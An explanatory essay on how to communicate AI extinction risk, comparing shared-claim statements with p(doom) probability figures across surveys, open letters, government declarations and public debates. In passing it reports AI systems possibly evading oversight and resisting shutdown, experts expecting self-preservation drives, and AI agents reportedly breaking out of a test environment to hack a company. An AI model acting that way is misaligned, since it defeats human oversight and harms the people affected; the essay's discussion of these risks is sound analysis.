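# Communicating Agreement That AI Risk Is Serious While Experts Disagree on Its Probability

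## What experts disagree about, and the two ways of reporting it

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm that would cripple or end human civilisation. Others with the same training and standing put the danger near zero. The worst cases, called existential catastrophes, are human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, experts mostly worry that people could cause one by using very powerful AI as a weapon or by losing control of it.

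Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The International AI Safety Report is a regular review of the evidence by a large international group of experts. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the group thinks loss of control could happen if AI systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down, but notes that experts' views on its likelihood vary widely. Loss of control need not end in extinction, and extinction could happen without it (someone could use an obedient AI to make a pathogen), so estimates of their likelihood are not interchangeable.

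P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Axios notes that people define "doom" differently, with some meaning literal extinction and others including the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Published figures also differ in time span (the next ten years, this century, ever) and in what they assume. A researcher might think there is a 40% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if someone does. Not counting the risk from weaker systems, the researcher's overall estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. A journalist could accurately quote the researcher's figure as either "50%" or "20%". Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against direct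 comparison for these reasons.

### How far apart the estimates are

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who founded the company AMI Labs, is at the low end. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports LeCun's estimate as effectively zero, and Axios quotes LeCun calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". At the other end is the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99% in Field's paper and 99.99% in Axios. (The first figure leaves humanity a chance of one in a hundred and the second a chance of one in ten thousand, which gives some idea of how loosely people hold these numbers.)

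Several well-known estimates fall between the two. Axios lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Estimates from 2026 are hard to compare. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, gave about 50% without specifying a time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments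 do not regulate AI and developers do not agree to slow down. Williams may well be more pessimistic than Irving, but these figures aren't enough to tell, because someone who agrees with Williams's estimate but expects regulation or a slowdown could have an overall estimate below Irving's.

The results of a group poll can also depend on who is asked. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

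People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it or attend such a summit. The organisers cautioned that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already decided that these risks warrant dedicated work. So the 25% median describes opinion inside one professional community and can't be taken as the view of AI experts in general. The respondents were also not all estimating the same thing. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence over it.

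### The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The figure that journalists quote most often, 5%, comes from a much broader group. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) responded. The results appeared in a 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and then in an October 2025 journal article of the same title by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

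To see how much the wording mattered, the team asked each respondent one of three randomly chosen versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the respondent estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
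| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are two to four times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026) reanalysed the answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. Half the respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the overall mean to reach 16.2%. "Researchers put the risk at 5%" and "researchers put the risk at 16%" are therefore both accurate summaries of the same answers, but they leave readers with rather different impressions.

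The median in the second row is twice as high as the first, which is odd because extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so a consistent group could not find it more probable. Most of the doubling comes from rounding. The two sets of answers are very similar, but people answer such questions with numbers like 5 and 10, so raising the share who say "10% or more" from 47% to 51% moves the median from 5% to 10%.

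Every respondent was also asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. The assumption should, if anything, raise the figure, but the mean was well below those in the table, probably because respondents also had to spread their probability over the good outcomes.

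Critics objected to the questions as soon as the preprint appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that almost any result can support an alarming conclusion once respondents must assume high-level machine intelligence. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the six venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others mentioned that AI Impacts receives money from funders connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the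 gravest threats to humanity.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people could not easily join or refuse because of their views on extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Grace's best evidence against the charge that worried people inflated the result is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

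That reply answers the question of who responded fairly well. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), such samples may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, so selection could also push the other way. The reply is weaker on the complaint about what the answers mean. If people who have barely considered the matter give the same median as everyone else, 5% may partly be what a person writes down for "unlikely, but I can't dismiss it". Grace concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across framings, and that nobody knows how much of the 5% is extinction and how much is disempowerment. Dietterich's point about the built-in assumption applies to the question on long-run outcomes, but not to the three questions in the table, which don't contain that assumption.

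Other groups have given much lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and 3% among AI experts. The summit attendees' 25% is about 65 times the superforecasters' median. The summit question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, which accounts for some of that gap but seems unlikely to account for most of it.

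The 2023 survey, the tournament and the summit's poll all predate July 2026, when, according to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its FAQ, written after the journal article came out, still listed those results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is an opinion about policy, not a probability that can be compared with the 5%.

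People who ask a chatbot will probably get answers that vary less than the experts' do. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the first of the 2023 questions. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models mostly repeat what people have written, including published polls, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

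### Why the estimates differ

Experts disagree mostly about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. Moderate differences on each question can produce very large differences in the estimated probability of catastrophe. For example, two hypothetical researchers might both think a catastrophe requires that someone builds sufficiently capable systems, that those systems tend to seek power against human wishes, and that companies deploy them without effective safeguards. One gives these steps probabilities of 90%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to 27%. The other gives them 30%, 10% and 20%, which multiply to 0.6%. Neither holds an extreme view on any single step, but their totals differ by a factor of 45.

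The 2023 respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When the team asked instead when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event. If a change in wording can shift the group's estimate by about 70 years, individual experts can easily differ by decades.

Field's survey is mainly about how advanced AI would behave. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that people may fail to control, and expects drives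 towards self-preservation to emerge. The first group knew less about AI safety research, but the survey can't show that this explains their lower concern, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. The sample is also small, and most of its safety researchers came through a single fellowship.

Deployment depends on politics and competition, and AI researchers have no special expertise in either. Williams's 70% applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so anyone who wants an overall estimate from it must also guess what governments and companies will do.

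### Two messages

Someone who has to tell the public about all this in one sentence can lead with what most experts may have in common, or with a number. A message of the first kind might read:

Most AI experts accept that people could lose control of advanced AI and that research to prevent this deserves more effort, though they disagree about how likely such a loss of control is.

And one of the second kind:

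In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

The first way is to lead with shared claims, narrow statements that most experts supposedly accept whatever probability they give to catastrophe. This is honest only if most of them do accept both halves. People already do this. In Pacing the Frontier (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to help build the means to slow it. They gave no figure. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He gave no figure either, and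 a listener could take "meaningful" to be 2% or 40%.

The second message gives the listener a number. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a claim of this kind in September 2026, when an Anthropic employee put a number on extinction. The writer of such a message must first choose whose number to use. The second message could have given 10% from the question about control, 16% from the mean, 25% from the summit's attendees, or 0.38% from superforecasters, all with equal accuracy.

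## The case for leading with what experts share

Someone who leads with a shared claim doesn't have to choose or defend a probability figure. People who favour this approach may still find such figures useful, and some publish their own estimates, but they think the shared claim should come first when the audience is the public or a government. The best-known attempt to do this is a one-sentence statement published in 2023.

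### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as should dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to society as a whole.

More than 350 people signed the statement, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Hinton, fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed the standard AI textbook's authors, professors at Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. LeCun, who then ran Meta's AI research, had not signed by that day, nor had any other Meta leader.

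The statement gives no probability or time span, does not explain how extinction would happen and proposes no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted it that way, telling Roose that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, quotes the further worry that in a longer text "people might object to small details". People could therefore sign whether they feared an engineered pandemic or loss of control, and whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%. But someone who puts it at effectively zero, as LeCun does, could hardly rank it with nuclear war in good faith.

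The Center wanted the statement to "open up discussion", because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that everyone else knows it. If every researcher in a laboratory privately worries about extinction but assumes that colleagues would find the worry silly, nobody speaks up, and nobody learns that the others agree. Hendrycks thought much of the field was in this position. Hendrycks told Roose that many AI researchers believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had shared their concerns only in private. An anonymous survey would create common knowledge less effectively, because researchers would learn how many people worry but not whether their own boss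 does.

Politicians quickly noticed the statement. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, shared it online and said that the government was looking at it very carefully. But the Center overstated the text in its own press release, which it headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had only said that both risks deserve priority. Readers could easily conclude from the headline that experts think the two are about equally likely, which the statement did not say. Later open letters have often asked for more. Pacing the Frontier, for example, included a request to the US government.

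### What a shared claim offers that a figure doesn't

If a campaigner cites Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, an opponent can cite LeCun's much lower one, and a listener who can't judge between them might reasonably ignore both. Citing LeCun works less well against "most experts accept that loss of control can't be ruled out", because that statement can be true even if some experts give very low estimates.

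Isaac King made a related complaint in a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Stop talking about p(doom)*. King wrote that opponents commonly dismiss p(doom) as a "made up, meaningless number", and the conversation then turns to whether anyone can give a probability for an event that has never happened. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, so a campaigner who uses one to support a claim that is also strange gives the audience two reasons to stop listening. King would just say "It's risky" and keep the numbers for people who are used to them.

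King's main evidence is that campaigners got the public to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously without resting their case on probabilities. This evidence is suggestive at best, since nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and the public knew they worked. A commenter under the post offered a closer parallel in the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists use to dramatise the danger of global disaster. The commenter thought it was effective because people understood it as a plea to politicians to change course rather than as a measurement.

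Supporters also think that shared claims move people from asking how likely the risk is to asking what to do about it. Another commenter on King's post objected that p(doom) doesn't depend on any particular response to the risk, so it sounds like a constant of nature and makes people fatalistic. A commenter on *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* compared humanity to people in a car heading for a cliff, who badly need to know whether they have one minute or ten days but only have to agree that the danger is "large enough to be worth worrying about". Under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, someone recalled a fruitless argument about the value of free speech in which the two people quickly agreed once they discussed specific rules for social media.

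That last story is one anecdote about a different subject. The car comparison is better, but it works because braking has almost no downside. A long halt to AI development would mean giving up a great deal, so whether a small risk justifies it depends partly on how small the risk is.

The evidence that more people will sign a shared claim is stronger, because it comes from something close to a natural experiment. In March 2023, two months before the Center's statement, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published a letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed, including Musk, but few came from the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He later signed the Center's statement, which, as Meyer points out, has hardly any nuance either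 but doesn't call for a pause.

The two letters are hard to compare directly. Hinton left Google between them and felt freer to speak, and Musk signed only the first. The pause letter also had more signatures at the time. The shorter text gained a different kind of signatory, the people in charge of building the technology. Meyer suspects they liked it because it made their products sound powerful without limiting what they could do. That is probably partly true, so a long list of signatures is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks.

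Finally, a sceptic can answer one person's figure, such as the Anthropic employee's estimate of more than 10%, by questioning that person's expertise, motives or employer. King worries that p(doom) has made "doomers" into a single group that people can dismiss "as soon as one of them makes a bad argument". A list of several hundred signatories from rival companies, universities and countries still carries weight if one of them is discredited. It gives less protection against an objection to all of them at once. The computational linguist Emily Bender made such an objection in 2023, arguing that people should worry about the harm corporations do in the name of AI and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

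### Agreeing on a conclusion for different reasons

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described agreements of this sort, in which people accept the same conclusion for different reasons, as "incompletely theorized agreements". One of Sunstein's examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same law, but they would make no progress if they first had to agree on their reasons. Judges are regularly in this position, since they must decide cases together even when their theories of justice differ.

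Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that two communities, one concerned with visible, near-term problems and the other with more uncertain, long-term ones, could cooperate on urgent policy questions without giving up their separate goals.

The Statement on AI Risk fits the description in that its signatories reached the same conclusion from different fears and probabilities. But Sunstein mostly had in mind people who differ on abstract principles and agree on a particular outcome, such as who wins a case. The signatories instead agreed on an abstract principle, that the risk should be a priority, and left the particulars open. Sunstein also recognised this form of agreement. People can all support racial equality and still disagree about affirmative action, because their disagreement returns as soon as someone has to apply the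 principle. Stix and Maas's proposal is closer to the form Sunstein mostly had in mind, since they wanted their two communities to back actual policies.

Another difference probably matters more. Each reason for protecting a species is enough to support the law, so nobody needs to ask which is correct. With AI, people disagree partly about probability, which affects how much they should be willing to do. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 50% can both call it a priority and still want budgets that differ by a factor of ten or more. On the other hand, disputes over AI are at least partly about facts, so new evidence could narrow them, while disputes about duties to nature may never end. For that reason alone, an agreement that starts research while the facts are unclear could be useful. Researchers attempted one in 2025 with the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of priorities for technical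 safety work.

### From Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

Governments have used the same approach. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI has "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control" as possible causes, but gave no probability. They observed that nobody fully understands what these models can do. That uncertainty makes a probability hard to defend, but they cited it as a reason that research into the risks is "especially urgent".

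Such wording is drafted with care. According to Fortune (2023), an earlier version attributed the harm to AI's "most dangerous capabilities". The final text changed this to "most significant capabilities" but kept the phrase "even catastrophic". The governments also wrote that their approaches "may differ" with national circumstances, which left each of them free to regulate heavily or barely at all.

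In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at Cambridge, read the declaration as international consensus that frontier systems pose significant risks. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, was less enthusiastic about the wording, which does not mention an AI takeover or human extinction, but thought the number and importance of the countries that signed were very good. Both assessments seem right. The countries agreed to less than the signatories of the Center's statement had, but in exchange the agreement included governments that cooperate on little else. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which describes loss of control in similarly careful terms.

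Three years later another UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind one principle, which the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), worded as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027, and proposed four starting points:

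- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham read the committee parts of a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they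 will work on more powerful systems. Burnham quoted no probability for any of this, and said the aim was to start a conversation in which "we are all talking the same language".

Unlike the claim the countries made at Bletchley about what could happen, Burnham's principle can be accepted without making any forecast, because it is about what should happen. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can still want humans to stay in control. The four points are also much more specific than anything in the Center's statement, so they may test whether a shared claim leads to shared action. Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, immediately pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, and asked whether the companies would really go along. Burnham answered that some people inside the companies had said intervention was needed. No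 other government has yet signed a compact.

### A minimal argument meets its critics

Governments negotiate a text until everyone can live with it. An author who simply publishes a minimal argument finds out afterwards who can't. In January 2026 the philosopher Richard Y Chappell tried to write down the least that anyone needs to believe in order to worry about AI. The argument in Chappell (2026), *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, runs roughly as follows:

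1. Humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later, and there is at least a 1% chance that it will do so within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive this.
3. Even if progress is gradual, humans could lose their power bit by bit.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction, and a 1% chance of building such a technology within a decade is enough to make the risk credible.

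Chappell concluded that AI risk "warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures", left open what those measures should be, and asked anyone who disagreed to say which premise they rejected.

An AI researcher with the username fergusq rejected several. Fergusq put the probability of superintelligence at "way less than 1%" in any given decade, and argued that language models are no evidence otherwise because they lack abilities such as working out what they can't do and then learning it efficiently. Fergusq also argued that AI risk isn't neglected, since companies, universities and governments already spend heavily on it, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. In one copy of the thread, this comment has 23 points and Chappell's post has 13. The numbers are small, but the forum's members are on the whole more worried about AI than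 most people, so a minimal argument ought to have been well received there.

Chappell replied that superintelligence is likelier than usual in a decade that has already seen surprising progress and when a fair number of experts think it could come soon. fergusq answered with the example of Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do. A century passed before anyone built a general-purpose digital computer, so fast early progress is a poor guide to how far away the goal is. Chappell countered that saying something will happen is very different from giving it a better than 1% chance, and that the present would surely count among the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. fergusq granted that Lovelace should have allowed for rapid progress, but thought superintelligence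 needs something other than current technology and that the chance of discovering it now is low.

The claim that current AI is irrelevant to superintelligence has become harder to defend in the months since. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development. But government attention to AI also supports the objection about neglect, and fergusq had insisted that this objection and the one about usefulness would stand even if the 1% figure were correct. Both are objections to the claim that safety research deserves more effort, so agreement about the risk itself cannot answer them.

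Vasco Grilo, another commenter, disputed the number, putting the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. Chappell never gave a comparable figure, but if "can't be confident" of survival means a 10% chance of disaster, multiplying that by the 1% chance of superintelligence gives 0.1%. That is 10,000 times Grilo's estimate, though it would include disempowerment as well as extinction. Chappell had hoped that asking for only 1% would avoid a dispute over figures, but the argument still relied on a threshold that Grilo could dispute. Even so, Grilo "very much" agreed that there should be some investigation and some precautions, and objected only to calling them urgent.

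## The case for leading with a probability figure

Grilo and Chappell could both endorse "some investigation and some precautions" although their estimates differ by a factor of about 10,000. People who would rather lead with a probability figure see that as a defect of shared claims, because the public can't tell from such a claim how worried Grilo or Chappell is.

The best-known argument for putting numbers on predictions comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied for decades how well experts forecast. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that Tetlock found many experts extremely vague and seldom accountable for their predictions. Suppose an economist warns that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis. The economist can claim to have seen it coming if the currency collapses, and can point to the word "may" if it doesn't. Nobody agreed beforehand what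 counts as a crisis or how long "soon" is, so no outcome could show the warning to be wrong. Tetlock's remedy is to tie the forecast to something people can observe, set a deadline and wait. If the forecaster also gives probabilities, other people can check how often the events rated at 10% happened.

Someone who says only that AI "could" cause a catastrophe has not said whether the chance is closer to that of an asteroid ending civilisation this century or that of a tossed coin landing on heads. "Cannot be ruled out" is no more informative.

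Giving a probability can also be more honest. Listeners usually assume that people make the strongest claim they are willing to defend. A doctor who thinks a drug has a one in ten chance of killing the patient, and says only that death "cannot be ruled out", hasn't lied but has misled the patient about something that matters. A claim that experts make together has to be weak enough for the least worried of them to accept, so it understates what the more worried ones believe. In September 2026 an AI researcher accused senior people in the industry of this kind of understatement, and a colleague's reply made one probability figure famous.

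### Coxon, Hubinger and the 10%

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was also leaving the industry. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his accusation that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

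Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried.

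Researchers had resigned over safety before, but few people outside the field had noticed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got roughly 1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, put the count at more than 150 million and noted that the country singer Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

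According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but it shocked people outside. They heard something like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

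Many commentators treated Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. The computer scientist Cal Newport had already accused the industry of "doom trolling" in June. His essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* took the new posts literally. On that reading, employees of an American company had said that they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction, might be unable to keep it from going off, and would keep building it.

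The marketing theory fits Coxon badly. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. The theory fits Hubinger only a little better, since companies don't normally attract investors by having a head of research announce that they have no plan for controlling the product. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, quotes another Anthropic researcher, Drake Thomas, who insisted that the staff were simply scared and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing". Wright still sees some truth in the theory, because talk of an unstoppable, almost otherworldly technology can help the companies that claim to be the only ones who can handle it. Neither the researchers' sincerity nor their financial interests show whether 10% is a good estimate.

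Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator already working on legislation to pause AI development, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. None of these proposals was yet law, but Lichtenberg found no reaction as fast or as bipartisan to earlier warnings, including Pacing the Frontier, a letter from industry employees that gave no probability figure and came out only two months before.

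The episode doesn't really show that figures move people and shared claims don't. The post that more than 150 million people viewed was Coxon's, and Coxon wrote "could". The number came from Hubinger's reply. Axios judged that the reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", but besides the figure, Hubinger gave a senior insider's confirmation and an admission that there was no plan, and nobody can say which of the three had that effect. Hinton had been giving odds of 10% to 20% for years with much less effect.

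Timing probably explains a good deal. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and the public had turned against data centres over the preceding months. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems increasingly plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against the claim.

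Critics also called Coxon's wording vague, as Tetlock's argument would predict. Forlini found the post unsupported as well, with nothing in it that the public or regulators could act on, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting". But these critics wanted documents, examples of negligence and proposals for legislation. A probability would have made the post more precise without supplying any of them.

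### The footnote to "meaningful risk"

The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the technique of training language models on human ratings of their answers. Chivers quoted the phrase "meaningful risk", about losing control, from Christiano's announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

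Chivers's news item gave no figure, so anyone who read only that would have thought Christiano had declined to give one. He had put it in a footnote to that sentence, which estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The footnote also appears in the LessWrong version, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026). Christiano wrote that the numbers only express subjective beliefs and give a rough sense of the size of the problem, and he didn't claim to have a model that could give exact answers.

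This looks like a sensible compromise, with plain words for the public and a figure for anyone who wants to know what the words mean. It also shows what the words alone leave out. Set against the three-year figure, someone who guessed 2% would have been out by a factor of about seven, and someone who guessed 40% by a factor of nearly three. On LessWrong, commenters discussed how far Christiano's new position had softened the prose. One suggested that readers extrapolate to what Christiano would have written without it. They would find that hard to do with an adjective. (A director can shade a number too, but has to decide on a false one to do it, which most people find less comfortable than choosing a milder word.)

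The figures also showed that Christiano's view had changed. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that on 10 November he told the audience at a public lecture in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Constantin (2026) gives his new estimate in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If "takeover" in November meant roughly what "loss of control" had meant in September, his one-year figure had more than doubled in two months. The phrase "meaningful risk" would have fit both estimates and hidden the increase.

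Coverage of the same lecture shows how easily a figure loses its conditions. Christiano said that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes that sentence in full, but it opens with the claim that a coin toss may be the best odds anyone gets of averting a takeover in the next year or so. This opening drops Christiano's condition, adds a deadline, and presents his worst-case odds as the best case.

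### A percentage with no data behind it

Most of the criticism after Hubinger's post was about the 10% figure itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts rest on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a hundred years of flights. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no reference class, or set of similar past cases, from which to calculate how often it happens. Shendruk thinks averaging many experts' estimates doesn't help because it only combines many baseless numbers into one. Shendruk draws on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

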